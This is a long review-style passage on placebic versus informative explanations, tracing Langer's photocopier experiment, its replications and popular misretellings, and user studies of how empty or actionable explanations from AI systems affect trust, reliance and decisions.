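An empty reason could raise compliance even among people who listen carefully, because they may infer a need the speaker hasn't stated, as Grice's convention suggests. Suppose a listener agrees whenever the stranger seems likely enough to have a real need, and requires more confidence for a big favour than for a small one. To use invented figures, the listener might put the chance of a real need at 30% after a bare request, 40% after the placebic reason and 70% after "I'm in a rush".

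If a small favour requires 35%, the listener agrees after either reason but not to the bare request. If a big favour requires 60%, only the real reason succeeds. A listener who weighs every word can therefore produce the pattern that Langer's group predicted, so even a large new experiment that confirmed the interaction would not show that people had been mindless.

The two accounts are sometimes hard to tell apart. Human Factors International's *just because. The persuasive pull of justified requests*, an article for designers of websites and apps, accepts Langer's account and describes the response to "because" as a reflex. But the article then says this reflex consists of assuming that the person must have some reason, even if they can't put it well, and that letting them go ahead is little trouble. Someone who went through those steps would be reasoning about the other person, perhaps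 quite sensibly.

Politeness is another possible explanation. The linguist Mark Liberman points out in Language Log's *Generalization and truth* (2009) that the bare request was also the shortest, so the experiment confounded giving a reason with saying more. A short request to a stranger can sound abrupt. Liberman also suggests that the placebic reason was so silly that people may have granted a small favour out of pity or amusement, or to avoid an argument. Any of these reactions would mean they had noticed how silly it was.

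Research on the word "please" shows how a phrase can be useful without carrying any information about the speaker's needs. In *The Magic Word?*, Chalfoun, Rossi and Stivers found "please" in only 7% of everyday requests. People used it when a request fitted badly with what was going on and so threatened "face", the regard that people expect from one another. Asking a stranger to step back from a copier they are about to pay for is such a request. A few extra words, whatever they mean, may show that the speaker knows the request threatens face.

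Some field experiments have raised compliance with phrases that contain no reason. Irrational Labs, a behavioural science company, summarizes two by Farley and colleagues (2019), who asked people either to fill in a questionnaire or to lend their phone. About 45% agreed to each plain request. When the researchers added "Feel free to say no", 76% agreed to the questionnaire and 95% lent their phone. Extra words can therefore have a large effect without looking like a reason, though this doesn't show that politeness explains the copier result.

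Researchers could separate these accounts by adding a request that is as long and polite as the placebic one but has no "because" clause. If this request worked equally well, the form of a reason would not explain the effect. They could also ask listeners how urgent the stranger's business seemed, since only the inferred-need account predicts that the placebic reason makes it seem more urgent.

### Later experiments

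The clearest support for the original result comes from Key, Edlund, Sagarin and Bizer, who repeated the copier experiment with students in 2009. Heino, Knittle and colleagues (2018), in *Simple and rationale-providing SMS reminders to promote accelerometer use*, call it the only published direct replication they knew of. They give its results as *d*, the difference between two groups divided by the standard deviation, which makes studies with different measures comparable. Psychologists often call a *d* of 0.2 small and 0.8 large. Compared with no reason, the placebic reason had an effect of 0.67 and the real reason 0.69.

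These figures look much like the 1978 results for small favours, though Key and colleagues excluded 34 of their 163 participants. If the remaining 129 students were split evenly into three groups, each effect has a standard error of about 0.22, and the presence effect is clearly above zero. The content effect is only about 0.02, but the data are compatible with anything from roughly −0.4 to 0.4. The study therefore supports the claim that an empty reason works better than no reason, but leaves open whether a real reason works better than an empty one.

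Key's group also looked at personality, according to *Would you give way at the photocopier?* (2009), a blog post about the study. Students who enjoy thinking hard, a trait psychologists call need for cognition, were as likely to give way as those who don't. This surprised the researchers, because such people are usually harder to persuade. The result may mean that mindlessness at a copier affects everyone alike, or that thinking about the request leads people to much the same answer as not thinking about it.

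Students who closely monitor their own social behaviour let the requester use the copier first less often than others did, although the researchers had expected them to be keener to avoid a scene. One suggestion is that they cared more about making the copies they had been told to make. This explanation came after the result, but if it is right, these students were weighing the request against their own errand.

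Two experiments that adapted the idea more freely, Slugoski (1995) and Pollock and colleagues (1998), found smaller effects. Heino and colleagues calculated these effects from the published figures, and the table lists them with the others. All the effects compare requests that gave a reason with requests that gave none.

| Study | Comparison | Effect (*d*) |
|---|---|---|
| Langer and colleagues | Small favours | 0.87 |
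| Langer and colleagues | Big favours | 0.13 |
| Folkes | All reasons combined | −0.03 |
| Slugoski | Requests that seemed small | 0.15 |
| Slugoski | Requests that seemed large | 0.21 |
| Pollock and colleagues | Small requests | 0.22 or 0.43, depending on whether an extra persuasion group counts |
| Key and colleagues | Placebic reason | 0.67 |
| Key and colleagues | Real reason | 0.69 |

In Slugoski's data, reasons helped very slightly more with large requests than with small ones, the reverse of the 1978 pattern. The figure for Folkes averages reasons that win sympathy with reasons that put people off, so a result near zero doesn't mean that reasons had no effect.

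Heino and colleagues ran a larger test in Finland. Students at vocational schools had agreed to wear an accelerometer, which records movement, for a week. The researchers offered them a text message reminder each morning, and 280 of 375 accepted. The researchers randomly assigned these 280 students to receive either a plain reminder to put the device on or one that began with a reason, such as "Because your participation is precious".

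The students who received reasons wore the device for an average of 4,550 minutes over the week and the others for 4,480. The 70-minute difference is about 0.04 standard deviations. The researchers had decided to treat effects between −0.3 and 0.3 as equivalent to zero, and the data passed this equivalence test. They also calculated a Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data. The data were 12 times as likely if average wearing times were equal among students who received reasons, plain reminders or no reminders than if all three averages differed.

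The result is less decisive in minutes than in standard deviations. Wearing times varied so much between students that the 90% confidence interval for the benefit of reasons runs from −262 to 402 minutes. The upper end is nearly an hour a day, and the researchers had considered half an hour a day enough to matter when planning the study, because it could bring a student from 9.5 hours to the 10 needed for a usable day of data.

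They also decided to recruit a second wave after seeing no difference in the first. They acknowledge that this makes ordinary *p*-values unreliable, and they used the Bayes factor partly to address the problem.

The trial also differs from the copier experiment in ways that make an effect less likely. The students had already agreed to the request, so a reason could only help them keep to it. Some probably didn't read the messages, and some had left home before the message arrived. The trial had no placebic group, and the researchers did not test whether students found the reasons good or empty. They accept that their results count only against the simple claim that reasons increase compliance, not against the narrower claim that they do so for small favours.

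Heino and colleagues nevertheless conclude that there are grounds for calling research on "because" a degenerating research programme. The philosopher Imre Lakatos used this term for research that keeps adjusting a theory to accommodate failures instead of making successful new predictions. One trial with text messages can't justify that verdict, particularly when the only direct replication succeeded. The reply to Folkes is better evidence for the verdict, because it replaced a testable prediction with a statement that nobody disputes.

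As of late 2026, the copier experiment appears to have no preregistered replication, meaning one whose researchers committed to their hypotheses and analysis before collecting data. The FLoRA Replication Atlas, a catalogue of attempts to repeat published findings, has 64 entries in *Studies published in the 1970s*. They include Langer's 1975 work with Jane Roth on the illusion of control, which has one successful and one mixed replication, but not the copier experiment. The catalogue is incomplete, since it also omits the studies by Folkes and Key.

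This gap matters less for research on AI explanations, because a study that compares a placebic group with a group that gets no explanation measures the presence effect directly. Such a study would be worth running even if the copier result were wrong.

### How the big favours disappeared

Many accounts of the experiment make it sound more conclusive than it was. In the published version of his Nobel lecture (2003), the psychologist Daniel Kahneman wrote that people in the experiment rejected requests that included no reason, but "almost any statement that had the general form of an explanation was accepted".

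Liberman compared Kahneman's description with the data and found that people had accepted many of the bare requests, including most of the small ones, and had refused half of the placebic requests. The size of the favour mattered far more than the wording, since people refused about 17% of small favours and 70% of big ones. Liberman mainly objects that Kahneman turned a difference in proportions between groups into a rule about how people behave.

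A reader defended Kahneman in the comments on Language Log, arguing that the passage was about situations in which people do little to check their own thinking, so only the small favours were relevant. The reader added that a review can't include every detail. This is a fair defence of leaving out the big favours, but not of saying that people rejected bare requests, which was untrue even when the favour was small.

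Robert Cialdini's *Influence*, a bestseller about persuasion, gives agreement rates for small favours of 94% with a real reason and 60% with no reason. The extract on Bookmate, an e-book service, attributes the difference to the word "because". The experiment can't separate the word's effect from the reason's, since the real and placebic reasons both began with "because" and the bare request had neither the word nor a reason.

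Other details change in the retelling. The Personal MBA, a business guide that cites Cialdini, moves the copier from New York to the Harvard campus and says an empty reason worked just as well as "because I'm late for class", a wording the experiment didn't use. James Clear, who writes about habits, describes the subjects as waiting in line, but the experimenter approached nobody when there was a queue. Even Heino and colleagues, who do discuss the big favours, give the two sizes as five and ten pages instead of five and twenty.

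Human Factors International also gets the number of pages wrong, but keeps the big-favour result and applies it to software. The article suggests that people will more readily enter simple details about themselves if a form gives a reason, which they may not read, but that a form asking for something more important needs a reason that makes sense. The first suggestion relies on the better-supported half of the 1978 results. On the second, the data only weakly suggest that a good reason helps, and they give designers no grounds to expect that an empty one would.

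## How placebic and actionable explanations are built and compared

A recommended chess move or pension age can be correct or incorrect, unlike a stranger's request to use a copier. A reason given with advice may therefore make people willing to follow it, and may also help them notice when it is wrong, which an empty reason cannot do.

Pias, Akter and colleagues (2024), in *The Drawback of Insight*, showed people 60 blurred photographs labeled by a simulated AI classifier, with 48 correct labels and 12 wrong ones. For a photograph of a trophy, the placebic explanation was "This is a trophy because it looks like a trophy", and the meaningful one was "because it has a gold-colored cup and a white square base". For the wrong label, "medal", the sample meaningful explanation mentioned a ribbon, so a user who saw no ribbon had a reason to disagree. The placebic explanation was that the object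 looked like a medal, which gave users nothing specific to check.

The copier request also differs from advice in who bears the consequences. At the copier the stranger gains and the listener loses a minute, whereas a person who follows bad advice is usually the one harmed, and so has a motive to read the explanation closely. Experiments vary in how well they reproduce this motive. Eiband and colleagues asked participants to plan meals for an imaginary mother so that their own tastes would not influence the plans, and Pias and colleagues paid everyone $7 regardless of their answers. In the Social Security study by Shymanski and colleagues, each year of error in a test answer cost participants a quarter of the maximum bonus for that answer.

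Advice also tends to repeat, unlike the request at the copier, which each person heard once. Some participants in the photograph study read the same tautology about one object after another. They may have noticed after a while that the explanations were empty, or they may have stopped reading them because the form was familiar, as Langer's account of mindlessness suggests. An average over all 60 photographs cannot distinguish these possibilities, but comparing early and late answers could.

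### Ways to write an empty explanation

Eiband and colleagues had a simple rule for writing placebic text. Each sentence introduced a justification with a word such as "because" or "since", but conveyed no more about the algorithm than participants could infer from the description of their task. Researchers have met this standard in several ways:

- They restate the recommendation, as with "This move is the most advantageous" in the chess study.
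- They restate the instructions. One text in the Social Security study told users that "PIA, age, and lifespan work together to determine the best times to file". PIA is the primary insurance amount, the basic monthly benefit. The participants already knew that these were the factors to consider.
- They write a tautology, such as the one about the trophy.

Software can also produce empty text. In *REV*, Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022) needed examples with no new information for a method of scoring AI-written reasons. They made these "vacuous rationales" by joining a question to its answer. For example, the question "Where can personal mushrooms be kept fresh?" and the answer "refrigerator" became "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator."

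A placebic explanation can easily include some real information by accident. In one placebic text, users of the meal app read that the recommended meal would give them a better result than the alternatives because the algorithm had calculated it. That reason is empty, but the promise of a better result may have told users something. Some participants in that group mentioned it when they explained their choice of meal.

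Shymanski and colleagues suggest that off-topic statements might also serve as placebic explanations. This stretches the definition, because a statement such as "Social Security began in 1935" would tell some users something they did not know, even though it would be irrelevant to the choice of a filing age.

Other control texts contain wrong information. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) studied explanations of forecasts of a household's electricity use, with language models in place of human readers. For their "placebo" condition, they shuffled the explanations so that each forecast came with one written for a different week. Shuffling keeps style and length much the same, which is hard to do with hand-written placebic text. But the shuffled explanations make claims about the wrong week, which a careful reader could notice.

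Random heatmaps have a similar problem, because they imply that certain words mattered when they may not have. Lai and Tan (2018), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, asked people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine. The heatmap shaded the ten words with the most weight in the model's prediction, and the control shaded ten words at random.

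Borrowed and random explanations are therefore not strictly placebic, and using them as the control can exaggerate the benefit of good content. Suppose people answer 70% of questions correctly with an informative explanation, 60% with an empty one and 50% with a misleading one. The informative content adds 10 points, but a researcher who used the misleading explanation as the control would report 20. But if people respond the same way to real and borrowed explanations, that is stronger evidence of careless reading than the same result with placebic text, because the borrowed explanations contain mistakes that readers could have noticed.

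### Two meanings of "actionable"

The Tulsa group defines an actionable explanation more strictly in the chess paper than in the Social Security paper. New information about the model is enough under the Social Security paper's definition, while the chess paper requires something people can use on their own later. The meal app's account of how it calculates calorie needs meets only the looser definition. The sample texts in both papers meet the stricter one, which is also more useful because it separates explanations that teach a skill from those that only describe a system.

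The older meaning comes from research on recourse, which Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, define as a person's ability to change a model's decision by altering inputs within their control. Suppose a model *f* rejects a loan applicant whose details are *x*. To find recourse, a program looks for the change *a* that solves

minimize cost(*a*; *x*) subject to *f*(*x* + *a*) = +1 and *a* ∈ *A*(*x*),

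where +1 means approval and *A*(*x*) is the set of changes this applicant could make. The set excludes becoming younger, for instance. The result might be to reduce debt from $3,250 to $1,000. If no change satisfies the conditions, the model offers this person no recourse.

*Learning Models for Actionable Recourse* (2020) gives the example "to get a loan, increase your income by $1,000" and adds that the size of the change must be reasonable.

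An explanation can be actionable in one sense and not in the other. "This person has a long lifespan, so they should file later" teaches a rule, but nobody can choose a different lifespan to get a different recommendation. The loan message tells an applicant what to change but doesn't teach the rule. A linear model approves applicants whose weighted total reaches a threshold, so the extra income someone needs is their shortfall divided by the weight on income. The message gives neither number, so a neighbour with a larger shortfall could not use it to work out how much more income they need. Ustun and colleagues distinguish recourse from explanation, because the changes that would reverse a decision do not necessarily reflect the main reasons for it.

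### One pension case with two explanations

Participants in the Social Security study saw a table with a person's lifespan and primary insurance amount, and moved a slider to choose a filing age. After they submitted an answer, they saw the best age, followed in two of the groups by an explanation. For one long-lived person, the placebic text began "Filing at 70 produces the most benefits in the long run". Participants already knew this, because they had seen that 70 was the best age and knew that "best" meant the highest total payout. The actionable text was the sentence about a long lifespan, which also mentioned higher monthly payments.

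Suppose the next case is Paul, who will live to 72 and could receive $1,400 a month from age 62 or $2,480 a month from age 70 (the amounts are invented). Filing at 62 would bring him $168,000 in total, and filing at 70 would bring him $59,520. A participant who has read only the placebic text might choose 70 again because it was right last time. One who has read the actionable text can apply its reasoning to Paul's shorter life and conclude that he should file early.

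If Paul were going to live to 95, he should wait, because his total would be $744,000 instead of $554,400. The two choices break even at a lifespan of just over 80 years. The actionable text does not include that number, so it helps most with very long or very short lifespans, and the participant has to guess for those in between.

Participants in all groups saw lifespans and best ages for up to ten practice cases, and an attentive person could have worked out the pattern without any explanation. The study therefore tests what explanations add to feedback that is already fairly informative. The researchers wrote both kinds of explanation by hand and based the actionable ones on how a public Social Security calculator works. Software-generated explanations might be less clear.

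### How much an explanation adds

Information theory offers a way to express the difference between the two texts. The formula here is an illustration, and the Tulsa group did not use it. Let *R* be the rule by which the system decides, *K* what the user already knows, including the advice, and *E* the explanation. The conditional mutual information is

I(*E*; *R* | *K*) = H(*R* | *K*) − H(*R* | *E*, *K*),

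where H is Shannon's entropy, the measure of uncertainty used earlier for the copier. The formula gives the average number of bits by which explanations reduce the user's uncertainty about the rule.

Suppose a participant starts with four possible rules in mind and considers them equally likely:

- everyone should file at 70
- everyone should file at 62
- people with long lifespans should file late
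- people with large benefits should file late

The participant then learns that 70 is best for a person with a long lifespan and large benefits. This eliminates the second rule and leaves three, so the remaining uncertainty is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. The placebic sentence would be true under all three rules, so it removes none of this uncertainty. The sentence about lifespan removes all of it because it fits only one rule. A pension adviser who already knows the rule learns nothing from either sentence.

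Jung and Nardelli (2020), in *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Personalized Explainable Machine Learning*, proposed a similar measure that also accounts for the user's background. Their measure is how much an explanation reduces uncertainty about the system's prediction, which makes sense for a user who is trying to anticipate it. But a user who has already seen the advice has no such uncertainty left, so every explanation would score zero. This user still doesn't know the rule behind the advice and needs it for the next case.

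The formula is hard to apply to real users because their beliefs are hard to measure. Chen and colleagues avoided a related difficulty by training language models to stand in for readers. One model predicts the answer from the vacuous rationale alone, and another from the vacuous rationale plus the rationale under test. The score is the second model's log probability for the answer minus the first model's. Researchers might adapt this method to check that their placebic texts are empty before showing them to people.

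Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, measure an explanation's value by how much it is expected to improve a person's decisions. By this measure, an explanation could give new information that removes a lot of uncertainty about the rule and still have no value.

Guo and colleagues also prove that when a program computes its explanation from the facts of the case and its own prediction, a perfectly rational agent who has both, and knows how they relate to the truth, gains nothing from the explanation. The table already showed the long lifespan, so the actionable text could help only because people had not yet made full use of the information they had.

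The formula can't distinguish random shading from a placebic sentence, which limits its use in choosing a control text. Random shading also scores zero because it has no connection to the rule. An ideal reader would know that the shading was random and ignore it, but a real reader may take it seriously and learn the wrong rule.

### Three groups and two effects

The presence effect and the content effect add up to the whole difference between an informative explanation and none. If *N*, *P* and *A* are the average results with no explanation, a placebic one and an actionable one, then

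*A* − *N* = (*P* − *N*) + (*A* − *P*).

The first bracket is the presence effect and the second is the content effect. The two can offset each other. In an invented example, participants miss the best filing age by an average of 3.0 years with no explanation, 3.4 with a placebic one and 3.0 with an actionable one. The presence of text added 0.4 years of error, perhaps by distracting people, and the actionable content removed it. Without the placebic group, researchers would see only the two equal averages and conclude that explanations make no difference.

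The estimates of the presence and content effects both depend on the same placebic group. If that group happens to contain unusually trusting people, the presence effect on trust will look too large and the content effect too small. With groups of equal size and equal spread, the errors in the two estimates have a correlation of −0.5. If researchers care equally about both effects, making the placebic group about 1.4 times as large as each of the others minimizes the sum of the two estimates' variances for a given number of participants.

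The content effect also depends on how informative the informative text is. In one pair of texts from the meal app, the app asked for the user's diet goal. The placebic text explained that the algorithm would use the goal to adjust the plan accordingly, and the informative text explained that the algorithm would take it into account for the plan and its nutritional values. Two groups reading such similar texts could easily give similar ratings even if they had read every word.

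### Other differences between the groups

Subtracting one group's average from another's isolates the effect of an explanation's presence or content only if the groups are otherwise alike. Text length is the easiest difference to check. The table gives word counts for published sample texts, using English translations for the meal app.

| Sample texts | Placebic | Informative |
|---|---|---|
| Meal app, four messages | 65 words | 127 words |
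| Photograph of a trophy | 10 words | 15 words |
| Chess, one puzzle | 6 words | 9 words |
| Social Security, three cases | 100 words | 80 words |

The informative messages in the meal app were about twice as long as the placebic ones, so if users had trusted them more, their length might have been the reason. In the Social Security samples, the actionable texts are shorter than the placebic ones, so greater length could hardly explain an advantage for them. Researchers can match lengths when writing the texts, or at least report them.

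Longer texts also take longer to read, which might give users more time to think about the case or leave them less time for practice. Participants in the Social Security study had seven and a half minutes for ten practice cases, so those who read explanations had less time to study the tables. Reading apparently took little time away from practice in the chess study, where users in all three groups attempted about nine of the ten practice puzzles on average. Recording how long each text stays on screen would help, though users may not be reading for all of that time.

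Tone is harder to measure. One placebic text in the Social Security study promised that a couple would "actually receive the best payout possible", which is more enthusiastic than anything in the matching actionable text. The real explanations in the meal app reported how certain the system was, and a user might trust a high certainty figure without reading the reasons. Researchers could ask people who do not know the hypotheses to rate the texts for confidence and friendliness, then rewrite texts whose ratings differ.

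Interruptions mainly affect the comparison with the no-explanation group. In the chess study, each explanation briefly blurred everything on the screen except the latest messages, while users who received no explanations were not interrupted. Shymanski and colleagues suspect that annoyance at the interruptions helps explain why explanations did not raise satisfaction. A fairer control would blur the screen for everyone and show the no-explanation group a neutral message, such as "The next puzzle is loading". The copier experiment lacked a similar control, a request as long as the placebic one but without a "because" clause.

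Even with all this matched, a placebic explanation is a weaker control than a sugar pill. Patients usually cannot tell a sugar pill from a drug by sight, but anyone who reads a placebic explanation carefully can see that it is empty. The studies by Eiband, Pias and Shymanski reduce this problem by showing each person only one kind of text. Someone who saw both kinds could easily compare them, and might judge the placebic text more harshly than if they had seen it alone.

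### Believing that an AI is helping

The placebo effect of AI is a separate phenomenon, despite the similar name. It occurs when people's experience or behaviour changes because they believe an AI is helping them, although it is doing nothing. They are deceived about the system itself, which need not give any advice or explanation. A placebic explanation, by contrast, may be true and may accompany good advice.

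In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022) told some of 369 participants that an AI would adapt the difficulty of word puzzles to them. There was no AI. Participants who believed the AI was real expected to do better, but the description had no significant effect on their error rate. In a second experiment, 100 participants also rated their own performance more highly after using the sham system.

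Later studies disagree about whether such beliefs affect what people do. In *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt* (Kloft, Welsch and colleagues, 2023), 64 people identified letters that flashed on a screen. Even those told that an AI would make them worse expected it to help. A statistical model of their responses indicated that they took in information faster when they thought the AI was on. But in *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (von Felten, Müller and Schöning, 2026), 28 students used an ordinary computer mouse that supposedly had AI support. They expected to do better with the support, but their performance and their ratings of workload and usability did not differ.

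Kosch and colleagues distinguish placebo studies, which compare a sham system with a baseline, from placebo-controlled studies, which compare a sham system with a working one. Of the 27 relevant publications they found in their field, only four used a placebo control. The three-group design applies both comparisons to explanations. Comparing an empty text with no text gives the presence effect, and comparing a working text with an empty one gives the content effect.

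If everyone in an experiment believes equally strongly that an AI is involved, the placebo effect of AI should largely cancel out when researchers compare the groups, but it may not if the explanations strengthen that belief. All four placebic messages in the meal app mention "the algorithm", so they may have made the app seem more intelligent as well as giving a reason.

The Social Security study has a more serious version of this problem. The earlier chess study gave every group an AI agent that recommended moves, but in the Social Security study the no-explanation group had no agent. Any difference between that group and the placebic group could come from the empty reasons or from the apparent presence of an AI. A fourth group, with an agent that announced the best age but gave no reason, would separate these two effects.

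## Effects on trust and on judgments of the system

Eiband and colleagues ran what they believed was the first user study of placebic explanations in an AI system. They modelled it on the small-favour condition of the copier experiment, so they chose an everyday app with little at stake.

The 30 participants were Germans between 22 and 43 years old, all with a background in IT. The researchers randomly assigned ten to each of three groups, which used the meal app with no explanations, placebic explanations or real ones. Everyone planned meals for the same imaginary mother, a 47-year-old nurse who wanted to lose four to six kilos in three months. She liked salad least and preferred something else, as long as this did not affect the result too much. For lunch, the app recommended a salad and offered two alternatives.

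### Ratings of the meal app

After planning the meals, participants rated statements about the app from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table gives each group's median rating for the statements about trust. The figures in brackets are averages calculated from the published counts.

| Statement | No explanation | Placebic | Real |
|---|---|---|---|
| The algorithm provides truthful information | 3 (3.4) | 4 (4.1) | 4 (4.0) |
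| The information is believable | 4 (3.7) | 4 (4.0) | 4 (4.1) |
| The app and its algorithm are trustworthy | 3 (3.2) | 4 (3.9) | 4 (4.3) |
| The algorithm helps me achieve my goals | 3 (3.3) | 4 (3.6) | 4 (3.9) |
| I trust the algorithm and its recommendations | 3 (2.9) | 4 (4.2) | 5 (4.6) |

Eiband and colleagues concluded that placebic explanations may produce similar levels of trust to real ones. They did no significance tests because the groups were so small. Averaged across the five statements, the presence effect is about 0.7 points and the content effect about 0.2, so most of the gain came with the placebic explanations.

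The last statement is the most direct measure of trust, and its median differs between the two kinds of explanation. The presence effect is 1.3 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.7 to 1.9, which is fairly convincing even with ten people per group. The content effect is 0.4 points, with an interval from about −0.1 to 0.9, so the real explanations may have added nothing to trust, or nearly a full point on a five-point scale.

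In the placebic group, eight of ten people agreed that they had understood how the algorithm processed the data and reached its results, compared with six of ten in the group with real explanations. Since the placebic texts explained nothing, these eight people probably thought they understood more than they did. Shymanski and colleagues cite a later experiment by Chromik and colleagues in which people rated their own understanding lower after being tested on it.

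### Who chose the salad

Nobody in the group without explanations chose the salad, but four of ten people did in both the group given placebic explanations and the group given real ones. This looks like the copier result for small favours, where an empty reason worked as well as a real one.

The groups are too small to establish that. Fisher's exact test gives a *p* of 0.09 for the comparison of none in ten with four in ten, or 0.03 if the two explanation groups are combined. The two explanation groups had identical results, but this is also weak evidence that they were alike, since the data are compatible with a true difference of 40 percentage points in either direction.

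Participants' stated reasons do not sound mindless. All ten people without an explanation said they had avoided the salad because the mother disliked it. In the placebic group, the four who chose it said they wanted the best possible result for her, so they gave the algorithm's recommendation more weight than her tastes. Three others knew that the salad would give a better result according to the app but did not want to overrule her. The remaining three thought the information was not enough to justify disregarding her preferences, so they had apparently noticed that something was missing from the text.

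In the real group, the four who chose the salad cited the system's high certainty. Five others had also noticed the certainty but thought the difference from the alternatives was too small to override the mother's wishes. The last person gave no reason.

The researchers asked participants for their reasons only after the planning was over, so participants may have made them up afterwards. But anyone who mentioned the promised result or the certainty must have noticed it at some point. Nobody asked the people at the copier for their reasons, so there is no similar evidence that they took in what they were told.

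Both kinds of explanation included the promise of a better result, but people without explanations never saw it, which complicates the comparison. The promise was relevant to the choice because the mother was willing to eat salad if avoiding it would affect the result too much. It could account for all four salad choices in the placebic group, in which case the empty reason that followed had no effect. A better control would have shown everyone the promise and varied only the reason.

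The real explanations also gave little information. The real reason for the recommendation was that the calorie and nutrient figures came from personal details the user had just typed in. Neither kind of explanation included how much weight loss the mother would give up by skipping the salad, although her request depended on that.

### An explanation that did worse than none

In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) found that a poor explanation can lower people's opinion of a system. They showed 60 students 40 photographs of cats and dogs, each with a label from a simulated classifier. The classifier made two mistakes for half of the students and twelve for the other half.

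A third of the students saw only the labels. Another third also saw red boxes over the parts of the picture that had supposedly determined the label, such as the animal's eyes, ears or paws. For the rest, the boxes covered trees in the background or nondescript patches of fur. The researchers drew all the boxes by hand and revised them until test viewers agreed about which ones made sense.

The students then looked at 50 new photographs without labels or boxes and predicted whether the system would classify each one correctly. Finally, they estimated its accuracy as a percentage. Those who had seen meaningless boxes predicted fewer correct answers than either other group. The type of explanation accounted for about 28% of the variation in how far students' predictions differed from the accuracy they had observed. The students who had seen meaningless boxes also gave lower percentage estimates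 than those who had seen no boxes. The effect appeared whether the classifier had made two mistakes or twelve.

This result is evidence against the idea that any explanation improves people's opinion of a system. It is weaker evidence about placebic explanations, because a box over a tree gives users information. Shymanski and colleagues note that such a box contradicts what users expect, whereas a placebic explanation does not. The box also gives users some reason for doubt, since a classifier that recognizes dogs by the trees behind them could easily fail on a dog indoors. Nourani and colleagues point out that such boxes might accurately show how a model works. A placebic version of their explanations might have put one large box around the whole animal.

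The meaningful boxes did not raise perceived accuracy above the level without boxes, though with groups of 20 the study could have missed a modest gain. Participants had little need of explanations to judge accuracy, because anyone can tell a cat from a dog and count the mistakes. Users of the meal app could not check whether the plan would work, so they had little besides the text to judge it by. The mere presence of an explanation may therefore affect trust more when users cannot judge the advice themselves.

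Nourani and colleagues measured how accurate the students thought the system was, because they expected perceived accuracy to influence trust. Although the paper's title mentions trust, they did not ask the students whether they trusted the system. The two can differ, as when someone thinks a program is usually right but would not want to depend on it for anything important.

The odd boxes may also have made students pay more attention. Langer's 1978 paper predicted that people start to think when a message breaks a familiar pattern, and more recent research on software suggests the same. "If the system works fine, you just go along with it," said Yuan Sun, who led a study reported by Penn State. Sun thought users need an explanation mainly when a system does something they did not expect, such as returning two matches or ten instead of the usual five.

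### Reasons from people and reasons from machines

In Langer's copier study, people heard the reason from someone standing in front of them. Two larger experiments tested whether people respond differently to an explanation depending on who or what appears to have made the decision.

Liu (2021), in *In AI We Trust?*, had 491 people use a website that they believed was an AI system for detecting fake news or assessing personality. Each person received no explanation, a placebic one or a real one. Some were told that humans had written the system's rules, and others that the system had learned its rules from data. Researchers call this difference the "agency locus", which is external if humans made the rules and internal if the machine generated them (Aquilino, Bisconti and Marchetti, *Trust in AI*).

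Liu found that people felt less social presence with the system that used machine-learned rules, which increased their uncertainty and lowered their trust. Explanations reduced uncertainty and raised trust, though in different ways for the two kinds of system. Shymanski and colleagues summarize Liu as finding that placebic explanations helped when people thought the explanation came from a human, but not when they thought it came from a machine. This overstates the contrast, because both of Liu's systems were supposedly AI and differed in who had made the rules.

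Uncertainty in this research means how uncertain people feel. Aquilino and colleagues took six questions from Liu's study, including "How well did you feel you know this system?" and one about how confident people were in predicting its judgments. None of the questions tests whether those predictions would be right. A placebic explanation can therefore lower uncertainty as Liu measured it, even though it provides no information, in the information-theoretic sense, about the system's rule.

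Lee and colleagues (2022) asked 384 people about comments that a moderator had removed from a news website. The moderator was either a human or an AI, and gave no explanation, a placebic one or a real one. People were more likely to suspect political motives behind the AI's removals than the human's when the remaining comments disagreed with their own views, or when they saw no explanation. A real explanation reduced suspicion compared with none, but only for the AI moderator.

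Shymanski and colleagues report that placebic explanations in this study made human moderators seem less biased, but not AI ones. If both findings are right, an empty reason helped the human moderators and a real one did not, which neither Langer's theory nor its rivals would predict. The findings about the AI moderator are easier to explain, since people became less suspicious of it only when it gave an informative reason.

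A difference between sources is hard to reconcile with the claim that any reason will do. If people respond only to the form of a reason, the same empty words should work equally well from any source. Neither of the two cues in the 1978 script depends on who is speaking.

The difference makes more sense if people treat an empty reason as a sign that the speaker has a better one but has not stated it. Suppose a moderator writes, "I removed this comment because it was not suitable." Readers can imagine a person who read the comment and objected to something in it. They may find it harder to imagine an unstated reason behind a program's decision, especially if the program learned its rules from data. On this account, programs with human-written rules are an intermediate case, because a person with understandable motives wrote the rules.

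A defender of the mindlessness account could reply that people learned the script from other people, so they follow it only when a human seems to be involved. This is possible, but it adds a third cue to the theory after the results were known. Researchers could test it by asking people what they think the moderator's real reason was. If empty reasons work because people supply the missing reason themselves, those who accept a human moderator's explanation should be able to suggest one.

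Liu's and Lee's results also seem to conflict with those of Eiband and colleagues, whose placebic texts raised trust even though they attributed everything to "the algorithm". Participants with a background in IT may have assumed that programmers had written the algorithm's rules, which would make the meal app similar to Liu's system with human-made rules. The stakes also differed, since a meal plan is unlikely to raise suspicions of political bias.

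More recent work suggests that beliefs about machines also influence trust. In *When an AI Says It Is False*, Liao, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran a preregistered experiment in which 291 American adults saw a human or an AI flag misinformation. The fact-checker relied on evidence, on telltale features of fake news, or on a method that users could not inspect. Trust depended on how strongly the interface triggered the "positive machine heuristic", the mental shortcut of assuming that machines are accurate and objective. People who already assume this may need little from an explanation, but an empty one may be far from enough for people who suspect machines of bias.

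### Saying one thing and doing another

All of these trust scores are self-reported, and users can rate a system highly while ignoring its advice. Sadeghi, Pöttgen and colleagues distinguish "perceived" trust from "demonstrated" trust, which is close to reliance. They measured both in a survey experiment on misleading explanations with 162 people.

Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023), in *My, my, how can I resist you?*, found a hint that explanations can push the two in opposite directions. They asked 80 people to judge whether ten old Eurovision Song Contest entries had finished first or last. Participants read the lyrics and heard 20 seconds of each song before choosing. They then saw predictions attributed to an AI called ABBA-cadabra and could change their answers. There was no real AI; the researchers had set the accuracy of the predictions at 50% and made them differ from each participant's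 choices on up to about half of the songs.

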